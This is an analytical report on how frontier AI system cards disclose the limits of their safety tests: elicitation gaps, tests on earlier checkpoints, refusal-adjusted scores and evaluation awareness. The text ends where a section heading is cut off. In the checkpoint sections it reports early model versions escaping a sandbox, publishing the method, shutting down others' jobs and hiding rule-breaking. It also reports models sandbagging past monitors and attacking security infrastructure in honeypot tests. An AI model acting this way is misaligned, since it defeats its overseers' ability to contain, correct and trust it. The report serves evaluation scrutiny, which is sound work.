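# How frontier model system cards from 2024 to 2026 disclosed the limits of their own safety evaluations

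## System cards and the safety tests they report

A system card is a document that an AI developer writes and publishes with a new model, usually on the day of release. It covers the safety tests the developer ran, the safeguards it added and the risks it thinks remain. Google and some other developers call theirs model cards. For most people outside the company, the card is the fullest account they will get of why the company thought the release was safe.

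The cards of 2024 to 2026 also describe limits of the tests. Testers may not have drawn out everything a model can do, or may have tested a different version from the one customers receive. The model may have recognised that it was being tested, or may have underperformed on purpose. These problems arise at different points between the first test and the release, and they don't all bias the results in the same direction.

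### From a few pages to 319

The system card developed from the model card, which researchers proposed in 2018. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) describes the model card as a short, readable document on what a machine-learning model is for and how to use it responsibly. Meta then argued for cards that cover a whole system (data, model and product together), saying that risk arises from the whole system and not from the model alone. It has published 22 of these system cards, on topics such as how Facebook and Instagram rank posts. OpenAI and Anthropic instead use the name for a long safety report on one new model.

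Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 is 319 pages long, according to Bike4Mind's archive page *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*. Both names refer to the same underlying model. Fable 5 is the public version, with filters that block dangerous work in biology and cybersecurity, and Mythos 5 is a version for vetted partners with some of those filters lifted. About 120 pages of the card cover the alignment assessment, which tests whether the model behaves as its developer intends, and about 40 cover tests for catastrophic risks. About 36 pages of the alignment assessment discuss its own limits, under the heading "Reliability of this assessment". Anthropic published the *System Card* (2026) for the successor, Claude Fable 5.1, twelve weeks later. A LessWrong review, *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, gives its length as "200+" pages.

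Some releases get much less documentation. OpenAI's *Update to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), a short supplement for GPT-5.2, described the company's safety approach as "largely the same" as before. For GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026, OpenAI published a full card as a web page, along with a brief *Safety overview* (2026).

### The three safety frameworks

A test score means little without a standard for what score would be alarming. Developers set that standard in a separate document called a safety framework, which defines capability thresholds. These are levels of dangerous ability that trigger stronger safeguards.

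OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025): biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It sets two thresholds for each: High, which calls for safeguards before release, and Critical, which also calls for them during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence, and OpenAI's leadership decides. OpenAI (2026) still called this arrangement its foundation in May 2026, when it published a companion document on its legal duties.

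Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), at version 3.4 since July, sets thresholds for help with known chemical or biological weapons, help with novel ones, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. For each threshold, it separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what the company recommends for the whole industry but will not promise to do alone. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on all its models, which the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer must approve. A system card covers one new model and how that model changes the latest assessment.

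Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026) defines Critical Capability Levels, at which a model without mitigations could pose a heightened risk of severe harm, and lower Tracked Capability Levels for lesser but still significant risks. The company runs "early warning evaluations" to see how close a model is to each level, and it releases a model that has reached a level only if it judges the remaining risk acceptable.

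In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, the median was 18% and the lowest score was 8%. Phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate" appeared at decisive points, which makes it hard for outsiders to predict what a company will do or to tell afterwards whether it kept its commitments. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since revised their frameworks. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research group GovAI welcomed the Risk Reports introduced in Anthropic's revision but noted that they still rest largely on self-reporting.

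### From a test to a release

Testing starts with the choice of a checkpoint, a saved version of the model at one point in its training. For Mythos 5, Anthropic ran some of its biology tests on the final model and others on an earlier "helpful-only" version, one without the safeguards that make a model refuse harmful requests. The tests on the earlier version included the red teaming, in which specialists try to get dangerous help out of the model, and the uplift trials, which measure how much the model's help adds to what people can do. The choice of checkpoint can therefore create a mismatch between the tested model and the released one, and so can later updates. Google DeepMind repeats its full assessment for a new version only if the version is materially more capable and the gain could undermine the earlier case for accepting the risk.

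Elicitation is the use of prompting, tools, computing budget and training to draw out a model's full ability. OpenAI aims to match what a determined attacker could get, so it tests with the most capable settings, a variant that almost never refuses, and the best available scaffolds (the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks). It still treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model might do in the world. According to its policy history, Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts, though it thought the risk of a substantial underestimate was low (Anthropic, 2026). *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the testing organisation METR, compares twelve company policies, of which only seven cover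 elicitation.

The testers then run and score the tests. Many tests are automatic, but some of the most informative involve small numbers of people. In one trial for Mythos 5, seven chemists worked with the model and three with only the internet. The model's own behaviour can distort the results at this step. It may show evaluation awareness, which means recognising that it is or may be in a test, or it may sandbag, which means deliberately underperforming. A model may also recognise a test and still do its best. OpenAI defines sandbagging more broadly, as an ability and propensity to respond to evaluations in a way that differs significantly from performance under real conditions. Under its framework, testers can either find an elicitation method that overcomes the problem or assume a conservative upper bound on what the model could have scored.

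The developer compares the scores either with a level fixed in advance, which OpenAI calls an indicative threshold and Google DeepMind an alert threshold, or with an older model. Anthropic had concluded that Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 fell short of its automated-research threshold because a more capable earlier model had. Mythos 5 was more capable than any model before it, so Anthropic had to assess the threshold afresh. Comparison with an older model saves work, but it carries forward any errors in how that model was measured. Developers can also change the thresholds. On 26 May 2026, Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, saying the change was meant to track the threat better. Two weeks later it published the Fable 5 card with a verdict based on the new wording.

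That verdict depended heavily on judgment after the tests were scored. In one exercise, six pairs, each a biologist and an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to design a defence against an engineered crop disease. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease. Two of the three pairs without a specialist beat all the pairs with one, which suggests that Mythos 5 had made up for the missing expertise. Anthropic called this its strongest single piece of evidence on the novel-weapons threshold. It still concluded that the model fell short of the threshold, because it was weak at open-ended ideas and at recovering from critical errors, but described this conclusion as much less clear than for earlier models. In both companies, staff write up the findings for the people who decide: the Responsible Scaling Officer at Anthropic, and the Safety Advisory Group and then the leadership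 at OpenAI. A test's limitations matter only if they affect these decisions, by giving the decision-makers a reason to order more tests, widen a safety margin or distrust a reassuring result.

The last steps, safeguards and release, don't follow automatically from the threshold either. For example, Anthropic put new biology filters on Fable 5 even though it had judged the underlying model to be below the threshold.

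### What a model can do and what it tends to do

System cards mix two kinds of test. A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, for example in biology or hacking. A propensity evaluation measures what it tends to do when it has a choice, for example whether it deceives.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports both a capability test and a propensity test. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, GPT-6 Astra scored 100%. OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the material in training, so it built a second test from 20 more recent flaws, and Astra again did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Based on such results and experts' assessments, OpenAI placed Astra at the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The propensity test was a "honeypot", a trap with a tempting forbidden option. OpenAI gave the models very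 hard or impossible hacking tasks and watched whether they would attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of the tests that simulated the original benchmark, while Astra never did.

Weak elicitation or sandbagging would lower a model's score on the capability test and make it look less dangerous than it is. This matters a great deal when a developer concludes that a model is below a threshold, but much less once the model has crossed it, because the true score could only be higher. Neither problem could have misled OpenAI about a result of 100%.

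The honeypot results are harder to interpret. A model that recognises the trap has a reason to avoid it, so evaluation awareness could make Astra's zero look better than it should. But a model that takes the scene for a harmless exercise might attack more freely than it would on a real network, in which case Sol's 56% overstates its danger. OpenAI cautions that the figures describe behaviour under test conditions, not normal use.

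Methods that improve tests of what a model can do can make tests of what it tends to do less reliable. Pushing a model hard helps reveal its abilities, but in a test of its tendencies, the tester may end up measuring obedience. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, in experiments where testers pushed Astra to evade its monitors, it could underperform on evaluations without the monitors noticing. This is evidence of a worrying ability, but it doesn't show how often Astra would sandbag unprompted. Similarly, a helpful-only version of a model suits a capability test because refusals don't lower the score, but it is a poor guide to the behavior of a released model that has been trained to refuse.

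### Four questions to put to a caveat

A caveat helps readers only if it changes how they read a particular number. Readers can test this by asking which result the caveat affects, by how much and in which direction, and what the developer did about it.

An invented system card might say, "Our evaluations may not capture the full extent of the model's capabilities, and we continue to improve them." The reader learns that the scores may be too low, but not whether the biology tests or the hacking tests are in doubt, whether the gap is one point or fifty, or how the evaluations are being improved.

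Another invented disclosure might read, "We repeated 40 of the exploit-writing tasks with ten times the computing budget; the success rate rose from 40% to 55%, and we compared the higher figure with our threshold." From this, a reader can see that the original exploit-writing score was 15 percentage points too low on those tasks and that the developer used the better figure. A hundredfold budget might have raised the score further, but the reader knows enough to ask about that.

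Caveats often describe a limitation only in part. In a footnote to the Fable 5 card, Anthropic acknowledges that it did not directly compare the earlier helpful-only version with the final Mythos 5, and says it expects their risk-relevant capabilities to be broadly similar. The surrounding text identifies the affected tests, but the footnote gives no measurement to support this expectation and does not indicate which version might be more capable.

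A caveat can pass all four questions and still be wrong, because they measure only how much it tells the reader. Checking whether it is true requires access to non-public information. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public information rarely includes the precise conditions of an evaluation, and that outsiders have good reason to distrust companies "checking their own homework".

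The vague sentence above would fit any model, however its tests came out. If a developer repeated it in the same words from card to card, whatever the results, it would be boilerplate. Readers can find boilerplate only by comparing several cards. A repeated caveat may be perfectly accurate, because some limitations don't change between releases, but it adds no information about the new model. In April 2025, OpenAI adopted the position that any one-time elicitation is a lower bound, as a rule for all frontier models, so restating it in a later card adds nothing about that card's tests. Repetition also changes how people read. The LessWrong review *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* refers to "another giant system card" and then passes quickly over whatever had not changed much since three earlier ones. Even an experienced reader who does this could miss that the problem behind a familiar caveat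 had grown if the wording had stayed the same.

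## Incomplete elicitation: scores presented as lower bounds

A model can fail a test for reasons that have little to do with its ability. OpenAI's *o3 mini system card*, from January 2025, describes a test in which models had to order synthetic DNA from a supplier online. A version of o3-mini trained not to refuse succeeded 92% of the time with a web-browsing tool built by the software-testing company Ranger, and 0% of the time without it. The version with safety training scored 0% even with the tool. The missing tool explains the first zero and safety training presumably explains the second, so anyone who saw only one of these zeros might have concluded that o3-mini couldn't order DNA.

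Scores also depend on how much time and computing power the model gets. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had it try to break into a widely used web browser, supervised by experts who were not allowed to offer it ideas. Astra could search the web and run up to 64 helper agents. It produced its first working attack after 29 hours, so a one-day test would have recorded a failure. That attack was against a build that turned out to lack some of the usual protections, and Astra took another 12 hours to adapt it to the official release.

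Refusals can hide an ability completely. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio tested GPT-5's main reasoning model in 2025. The ordinary version refused every prompt in the agent tests, where a model carries out a biology task itself. The helpful-only version scored 0.975 out of 1 on one of those tasks, designing DNA fragments, according to OpenAI's GPT-5 card.

Sometimes a flaw in the test lowers scores. OpenAI had assessed models for AI self-improvement with a set of questions about its own research problems. It has stopped using the set, partly because some of the problems turned out to be unsolvable under the test conditions, which made a full score impossible.

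### How developers try to raise the score

The usual remedies are better tools, more attempts and versions that don't refuse. Each helps, and each leaves something out.

Besides giving a model a better scaffold, testers can add hints to see how far it is from succeeding. In April 2025, OpenAI built two simulated computer networks and asked o3 and o4-mini to break into them with only a goal, with a rough plan, and with part of the solution already written as code. No model tested succeeded with the goal alone or with the plan, but o3 and o4-mini often succeeded with the code. These results gave readers some idea of how much help the models needed, which the unaided score of zero would not have shown.

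Repeated attempts matter most when success is rare. OpenAI scores many hacking tasks by "pass@12", which counts a task as solved if at least one of 12 attempts works. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9¹², or about 72%. This is a sensible way to measure the danger from an attacker who can easily retry, but it is less useful for one who gets caught after one failure.

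The extra training that removes most refusals from helpful-only versions can also change the model in other ways. On SecureBio's test of knowledge about human pathogens, GPT-5's helpful-only version scored 42.9%, while the ordinary version, which rarely refused these questions, scored 53.7%. GPT-6 Astra's helpful-only version also scored lower than the ordinary one, 0.35 against 0.40, on a test of predicting how changes to a human protein affect its function. It did slightly better on two other tests. OpenAI reported the higher of the two results on the protein test, which is a reasonable precaution when neither version is reliably stronger.

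GPT-5's smaller reasoning model outscored the main one on the simulated network attacks. OpenAI thought this was probably because the main model's runs were typically shorter. If so, the main model's score partly reflected when it stopped working, and an attacker might have been able to make it continue.

### OpenAI's lower-bound statement, card by card

OpenAI has acknowledged these problems in nearly the same words since 2024. Near the start of the section on dangerous capabilities, it warns that test scores may understate what a model can do. The blogger thezvi includes the o1 version of this lower-bound statement in a long quotation in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*.

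| Card | Elicitation methods named | What the scores are a lower bound for | Effect of further elicitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1, December 2024 | Custom post-training, scaffolding, prompting | "Potential risks" | "Could elicit" more |
| o3-mini, January 2025 | Custom post-training, scaffolding, prompting | "Potential risks" | "Likely to elicit" more |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | The same, with a helpful-only model as an example | "Potential capabilities" | "Could elicit" more |
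| GPT-5, August 2025 | As for o3 | "Potential capabilities" | "Could elicit" more |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | Scaffolding, prompting | "Potential capabilities" | "Could elicit" more |
| GPT-5.4, March 2026 | Scaffolding, prompting | "Potential capabilities" | "Could elicit" more |
| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | Scaffolding, prompting | "Potential capabilities" | "Could elicit" more |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Scaffolding, prompting | "Potential capabilities" | "Could elicit" more |

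The list of things that might bring out more ability has hardly changed: more prompting or fine-tuning, longer runs, new kinds of interaction and different scaffolds. Between GPT-5.6 and Astra, the only change to the statement was that a lower bound "for" potential capabilities became a lower bound "on" them.

The biggest cut came in April 2025, in the o3 card. In the o1 and o3-mini cards, OpenAI had explained after the warning that people who use a model for weeks or months might get results that a short trial misses, and that the field of testing advanced models was still young. It concluded that it needed to release models in stages and watch how people used them. The o3 card kept the warning but dropped this conclusion, so OpenAI no longer told readers there how it planned to address the limitation.

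Changing "risks" to "capabilities" made the sentence more accurate, since a capability test doesn't measure how likely anyone is to cause harm. The change also came with the first card under the revised Preparedness Framework. The stronger phrase "likely to elicit" is harder to explain. OpenAI used it for o3-mini in January but had returned to "could" by April, although elicitation had not become any easier.

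By December 2025, in the card for GPT-5.2, OpenAI had dropped custom post-training from its list of methods. It still made helpful-only models for its tests, since it reports helpful-only results for several biology tests in the Astra card. The list of methods is therefore an unreliable guide to what the testers did, and readers have to check the individual results.

OpenAI attached a second caveat to the hacking tests for o3-mini, o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, in almost identical words. It began "As always" and warned that better scaffolding or elicitation could "substantially increase" the scores. The opening words presented the warning as one that applied whatever the result. The caveat was gone from the corresponding section of the GPT-5.4 card, by which time OpenAI was treating the model as High in cybersecurity anyway.

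OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) presents many results as curves that show how the score changes with reasoning effort, meaning how much the model thinks before it answers. If a curve is still rising at the highest setting, more effort might well raise the score further. If it has flattened, more effort probably won't help much, though a new tool still could. These curves are more useful to a reader than the statement that scores are lower bounds, which is the same in both cases.

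### Anthropic's more specific admissions

In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques. This admission was narrower than OpenAI's statement. Because Anthropic named the techniques, readers could tell the direction of the error but not its size.

In the Claude Fable 5 card of June 2026, Anthropic relied on an untested assumption that the earlier helpful-only model was about as capable as the final one. Such an assumption may not hold, since GPT-5's helpful-only version scored about 11 percentage points lower than the ordinary model on the human-pathogen test. Nothing suggests that Anthropic's helpful-only model was similarly weaker, but a direct comparison on a few tests would have shown readers the size of any gap.

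Anthropic did put considerable effort into elicitation in the crop-disease exercise for the same model. It paired each biologist with an expert in using language models, which reduced the chance that poor prompting would hide what the model could contribute. But the pairs had only 16 hours, so the exercise couldn't show what they might have done in a month.

### Refusal-adjusted scores: a worked example

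Refusals are the only source of error that developers can bound with simple arithmetic. If a model answers C of N questions correctly and refuses R, its raw score is C/N. A refusal-adjusted score counts every refusal as correct, which gives (C + R)/N. If the model had answered the refused questions, its score would have fallen between the two.

GPT-5.2's increased refusals lowered its score on a test of tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that laboratory workers learn by experience and rarely write down. When OpenAI counted refusals as passes, the score rose to 83.33%, above its expert baseline of 80%. By GPT-5.4, OpenAI was reporting scores for this test both with and without this adjustment, to avoid underestimating the model.

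For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported both scores on all four tests of whether a model could help a novice make a known biological weapon. SecureBio uses a third method, C/(N − R), which excludes refused questions. Readers can estimate the result of that method from OpenAI's two scores, assuming that refused questions earned no credit in the raw score.

| Test for GPT-6 Astra | Raw score | Refusals left out (calculated) | Refusals counted as correct | Threshold |
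|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.78% | 60.2% | 63.11% | 31% |
| ProtocolQA | 41.36% | 43.1% | 45.37% | 54% |
| Tacit knowledge | 63.33% | 86.4% | 90.00% | 80% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 48.44% | 57.0% | 63.46% | 36.4% |

The adjustment reverses the result on tacit knowledge. That test has 60 multiple-choice questions, so the two scores correspond to 38 and 54 correct answers, and the difference is the 16 questions Astra refused. Astra needed 48 correct answers to reach the threshold, so it would have had to get 10 of those 16 right. It got 38 of the 44 questions it did answer right, about 86%, so it probably could have done this unless the refused questions were much harder. With four options per question, guessing on the refused questions would have added about four correct answers and left Astra at 70%.

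On ProtocolQA, which asks models to find the errors in published laboratory procedures, the adjustment does not change the conclusion. Astra refused few of the questions, and even with full credit for those it fell almost nine points short.

It would be a mistake to conclude that Astra couldn't have reached 54% on ProtocolQA. The adjusted score assumes the best about refused questions and leaves the wrong answers as they are. More than half of Astra's answers were wrong, and a better prompt, a search tool or more attempts might have corrected some. With all its refusals already counted as correct, Astra would have needed to fix about one wrong answer in six to reach the threshold. Earlier results suggest that tools can matter on this test. Among the o3 and o4-mini models, the only one to beat the median expert's 42% was a helpful-only o3 that could browse the web. (Browsing brings a problem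 of its own, since a model may simply find the answers.)

OpenAI calls the adjusted figure a "conservative upper bound on performance", which is correct if "performance" means the score in this set-up. A few paragraphs earlier, it describes its evaluations as a lower bound on the model's potential capabilities. Both descriptions can be true of the same number, but a reader who sees "upper bound" beside a score below a threshold could easily think OpenAI has ruled the capability out.

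The adjustment also makes it harder to compare models over time. GPT-5.4 scored 65% raw and 83.8% adjusted on tacit knowledge. Astra's raw score was slightly lower but its adjusted score was about six points higher, so the apparent gain came entirely from extra refusals. OpenAI warns about this problem and attributes the large jumps on some tests mostly to safety training. Because a model that refused every question would score 100%, the method is safe for deciding whether to add safeguards but measures progress poorly.

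In the decision on Astra, the adjustment raised the number of tests above their thresholds from two to three. OpenAI was already treating its models as High in biology as a precaution before the adjustment appeared in its cards, so the third test confirmed an existing classification.

### Attempts to measure what the tests missed

METR made one of the few numerical estimates of an elicitation gap when it tested o1 in 2024. It gave the model computer tasks and improved the scaffold until the model did about as well as people given two hours per task. Even then, METR thought about 70% of the remaining failures were probably spurious, for example because the model misused the tools. METR also lacked information on the tool format o1 had trained with. As thezvi pointed out, that sort of problem might be very easy to fix.

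Spurious failures can lower a score substantially. If a hypothetical model succeeded on 40% of tasks and 70% of its failures were spurious, fixing all of those could raise its success rate to as much as 82%, though some of the rescued attempts would presumably fail later for genuine reasons. METR said plainly that its score was not a good upper bound, and its estimate of spurious failures showed that the score was a weak basis for reassurance.

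OpenAI gave a less precise judgment for its open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists recommendations on OpenAI's testing, including the ones it turned down. OpenAI tried a "best of K" scaffold, which takes the best of several attempts, on the hacking tests, and checked with its own researchers that it was using the best settings for fine-tuning. But it declined to apply a similar scaffold to every test, because it had already run some of these experiments and expected "limited" gains from more. The card identifies a specific thing OpenAI didn't do and explains why, but readers would need to know the size of the gains in the experiments it did run to judge the decision.

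For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model, METR considered more than current performance. Where progress seemed to be following the existing trend, it also projected an upper bound on performance over the following six months. This mainly protects against later progress and wouldn't necessarily cover a starting score that was too low because of poor elicitation. To check for that error, METR relied partly on assurances from OpenAI that it hadn't missed any important tools or techniques.

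Later tests have also shown that some earlier scores were too low. When OpenAI first tested ChatGPT agent, a product that can use a browser and other tools by itself, it failed all 16 attempts at one of the simpler simulated network attacks. For the GPT-5 card, OpenAI ran the same scenario 30 times, and ChatGPT agent solved it once. OpenAI attributed the higher score to the larger number of trials. If the true success rate was one in 30, a model would fail 16 attempts in a row about 58% of the time, so the first result was weak evidence that ChatGPT agent couldn't do the task. One success in 30 on an easy scenario was not alarming, and OpenAI's classification didn't depend on it, but a small number of trials can also miss a low success rate on harder tasks.

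Some corrections came from changes to the scoring. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that the public grader it had used for one of GPT-5.6's software-vulnerability tests couldn't always trace a flaw to its source, which limited how high scores could go, so OpenAI built a better grader. It also changed the scoring and test infrastructure for ExploitBench, and scores rose slightly.

The test of novel protein design shows how hard it can be to interpret a low score. The model saw five candidate proteins but wasn't told that exactly one would bind to a target. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.6%. Astra, a more capable model overall, scored 0.0%, and so did its helpful-only version, so refusals are an unlikely explanation. Someone who knew that only one protein would bind could have guessed it one time in five. OpenAI then found that some interim versions of its models had learned this fact from a variable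 name in the test software, and it retired the test. Astra's zero therefore seems to be weak evidence about its grasp of biochemistry.

### Can a lower bound support a safety decision?

The developers' basic point is sound, because no finite number of failures proves that a model can't do something. After 16 failures in 16 independent attempts, a success rate as high as 17% is compatible with the result at the usual 95% confidence level. That limit falls to about 10% after 30 failures in 30 attempts, and to 1% after about 300. These limits account only for chance variation under one set-up, not for a scaffold that nobody has built yet or a user who spends months learning how to get more out of the model.

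After testing o3, METR made a related argument that outsiders can give only limited assurances when they test a model only after training has finished. It thought better assurances might require testing during development, checking for deliberate underperformance and allowing for known elicitation gaps. On this view, describing scores as lower bounds is honest, and leaving that description out would encourage readers to trust the scores too much.

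Thezvi replied, about the o1 card, that "what you need, when determining whether a model is safe, is an upper bound!" A lower bound is enough to show that a model is dangerous, as with Astra's Critical rating in cybersecurity. But OpenAI also concluded that Astra fell below Critical in biology and below High in AI self-improvement. It needed some reason to think that the true abilities weren't much greater than the measured ones. The standard sentence is a warning that they might be, but it comes with no change to the score or the threshold.

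The statement that scores are lower bounds is not always correct, because some scores overstate ability. Astra's score on ExploitBench may be one of them. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different known flaw and used that to complete the attack. The o3 system card warned that models with web access could look up answers and score well without having the ability the test was meant to measure. Such a score is not a lower bound on that ability, but the general statement still covers it.

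The critics' objection is strongest here. A caveat that applies equally to scores of 5% and 79%, against a threshold of 80%, gives decision-makers no reason to treat the two differently. They need to know whether better elicitation could be expected to raise the score to the threshold. OpenAI publishes some of the measurements needed to judge this. For example, web browsing raised o3's score on the tacit-knowledge test by 7% but did not improve o4-mini's. Because o3 is an older model and the test was different, that gain can't simply be added to Astra's ProtocolQA score. But it suggests that a shortfall of almost nine points is not obviously safe, and that running Astra with and without extra tools would have been worthwhile.

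OpenAI used several biology tests to judge whether Astra was below Critical. In one, models had to predict how well variants of a virus shell would package their genetic material, a skill relevant to engineering viruses. GPT-5.5 scored 0.528, GPT-5.6 Sol 0.529 and Astra 0.528, against a threshold of 0.600. The skill may have stopped improving across these three successive models, or something in the test may have held them all back. In the July card, OpenAI describes the computer available to the model as having a graphics processor (the kind of chip best suited to running protein models). In the September card, it describes only an ordinary processor. If the equipment did change, Astra may have matched its predecessor with a weaker computer. Running Astra again on the July set-up would help to settle which explanation is right.

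## Tests run on a version other than the released model

A score applies to the checkpoint that the testers used, and customers often receive a later one, mainly because time is limited. METR (2026) had access to Claude Opus 5.5 for 10 business days and tested its capabilities on five tasks. When outside testers measured how well Claude Mythos Preview could do AI research by itself, the tasks ran so slowly that the model completed only a limited number of experiments. Anthropic gave its staff the first early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026 and published the system card on 7 April. It adjusted the training several times during that period, so testers who insisted on the final version would have had only part of those six weeks.

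Early tests are also useful in themselves, because a developer's staff start using a model before it is finished. Anthropic kept the first version of Mythos Preview out of its internal coding tools for 24 hours while a team ran about a dozen quick checks. The team found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead. (The most worrying behaviour emerged only afterwards, in monitored internal use.)

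Test results from an early version of a model may not apply to the version the developer releases, because training in between can make the model more or less capable or change its behavior. Apollo Research, an outside tester, advised against releasing an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4. It later had access to early snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6.

### The o1 dispute

OpenAI ran the dangerous-capability tests for o1's December 2024 system card on an earlier checkpoint that didn't follow instructions as well as the released model. The card showed o1 doing worse than o1-preview, the version it replaced, on several of OpenAI's own tests. When Dylan Patel, who writes about the AI industry, asked on social media what OpenAI had done to make the model worse, an OpenAI employee who posts as Roon replied that the released o1 was better than the preview "in every meaningful way".

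In the card, OpenAI lists a near-final checkpoint and a release checkpoint, and argues that the results from the earlier one carry over. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed the card about a week after the release, and had drafted his whole review before he learned that the tested and released versions differed. He complained that OpenAI hadn't even found time to say on the card that it was out of date, so he had evidently not seen OpenAI's explanation. Either OpenAI added the list later or he missed it.

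He objected that OpenAI had published results for a substantially weaker model under o1's name, although the tests were meant to find out whether o1 was dangerous before its release. He had the same complaint about o1 pro, a more powerful version released alongside it. On 11 December he sent OpenAI his draft and asked which parts of the card described the final o1 or o1 pro, but two days later he had received no substantive answer.

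Roon said the mismatch arose because progress was so fast that OpenAI had more cards to write, and because the dangerous-capability tests were meant to certify that a model wasn't dangerous, not to show off what it could do. The second reason makes the problem worse, because a safety certificate based on an understated ability may be wrong.

Whether the earlier results apply to the released model depends on the test. Better instruction-following probably adds little to a model's score on multiple-choice virology questions, but it could add a lot on tasks that require using tools over many steps, where METR had found many spurious failures. OpenAI's argument is therefore weakest for the hacking and autonomy tests, the two areas in which it rated o1 "Low", the lowest rating on its scale at the time.

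The mismatch probably didn't hide a dangerous model. Thezvi thought o1 might deserve a "Medium" rating in more than the two areas where OpenAI gave it one, but he would have been surprised by a "High". He worried that the same mistakes could one day lead OpenAI to rate a "High" model as "Medium".

He also assumed that the mismatch affected the jailbreak tests, in which people try to trick a model into breaking its rules. The o1 in the card had become easier to jailbreak with one set of published techniques, and he couldn't tell whether the released version had the same weakness. Roon's explanation covered only the capability tests. A list of the checkpoint used for each test would have shown whether his assumption was right.

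### Later wordings

xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) deals with the whole matter in one sentence: "All evaluations in this report were conducted on a near-final release checkpoint." This is clearer than o1's card was to its first readers, since it applies to every result. But xAI doesn't give the checkpoint's date or describe the training that came after it, and it doesn't argue that the results carry over. "Near-final" could mean a day before release or a month. A reader can't even guess whether the released model was stronger or weaker.

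The omission may not have mattered much here. xAI's main conclusion about dangerous capabilities was that Grok 4 Fast remained below Grok 4, a larger model already on the market. A small late gain would matter only if the two were nearly level, but xAI did describe Grok 4 Fast as approaching Grok 4. Part of the card also seems to come from another document, because xAI refers to its training of "Grok 4 Code" in the passage on refusals.

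In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic instead says that all results come from the final snapshot with its safeguards unless otherwise noted. The exceptions include tests on a helpful-only version and accounts of how earlier snapshots behaved. A reader can therefore assume that an unmarked result describes the model that partners received.

Some of the most alarming passages in the card describe earlier versions of the model. A tester told one early version to break out of a secured computer and contact the researcher. It did so, then posted details of its method on public websites without being asked. Another was asked to stop a single test job and shut down everyone's. In a few cases, early versions broke a rule and then tried to hide it. Anthropic's monitoring found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million transcripts from its coding tool, and none from the final version. The most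 severe incidents all came before some of Anthropic's most effective changes to training.

Anthropic discloses the direction of the difference and a plausible cause. The disclosure is more reassuring if staff had used the final version heavily. If cover-ups happened once in a million transcripts, Anthropic would need about three million transcripts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Anthropic says that the reckless behaviour in general does not seem to have disappeared completely.

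When outside testers used an early version, Anthropic sometimes said how it expected the final model to differ. It compared an earlier version of Mythos Preview with competitors' models on a public set of alignment tests, and said the final version should be more robust. For the outside cybersecurity tests, it said only that the testers had "an early snapshot".

### How a newer snapshot changed the cybersecurity results

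In those tests, the early snapshot completed a simulated attack on a corporate network, which no other frontier model had done. It failed a second simulation of an industrial control network. Anthropic treated this failure as a limit on how much the model could have improved on earlier ones.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) then received a newer checkpoint. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, this version completed both of the institute's simulated networks, including Cooling Tower, which it solved in 3 of 10 attempts and no model had solved before. Anthropic's card doesn't name the outside tester, but Cooling Tower appears to be the simulation that the early snapshot had failed. If so, the limit Anthropic inferred from that failure applied to the snapshot but not to the model its partners were using.

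On the other network, which tests a 32-step attack called The Last Ones, the newer checkpoint succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10 for the older one. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reports that Anthropic gave the newer checkpoint to partners. This increase alone is weak evidence that the newer checkpoint is better, because if the two were equally good, the newer one would still lead by at least this much about 18% of the time, given nine successes in twenty attempts.

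Broader evidence also points to a real improvement. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index. On that index, the April version of Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the previous trend. The early version was very close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was two to three months ahead. Epoch AI says that people who argued Mythos Preview was no better than GPT-5.5 were relying partly on results for the early version and partly on benchmarks where both models were already near the maximum score.

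AISI's first report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, used the same name for the older checkpoint as Anthropic used for the product, which made the two easy to confuse. METR's widely quoted estimate of the model's abilities also came from an early version, in March 2026. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports the estimate that the model succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person at least 16 hours. Even for that version, the uncertainty was wide, from 8.5 to 55 hours.

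### An early version that was stronger

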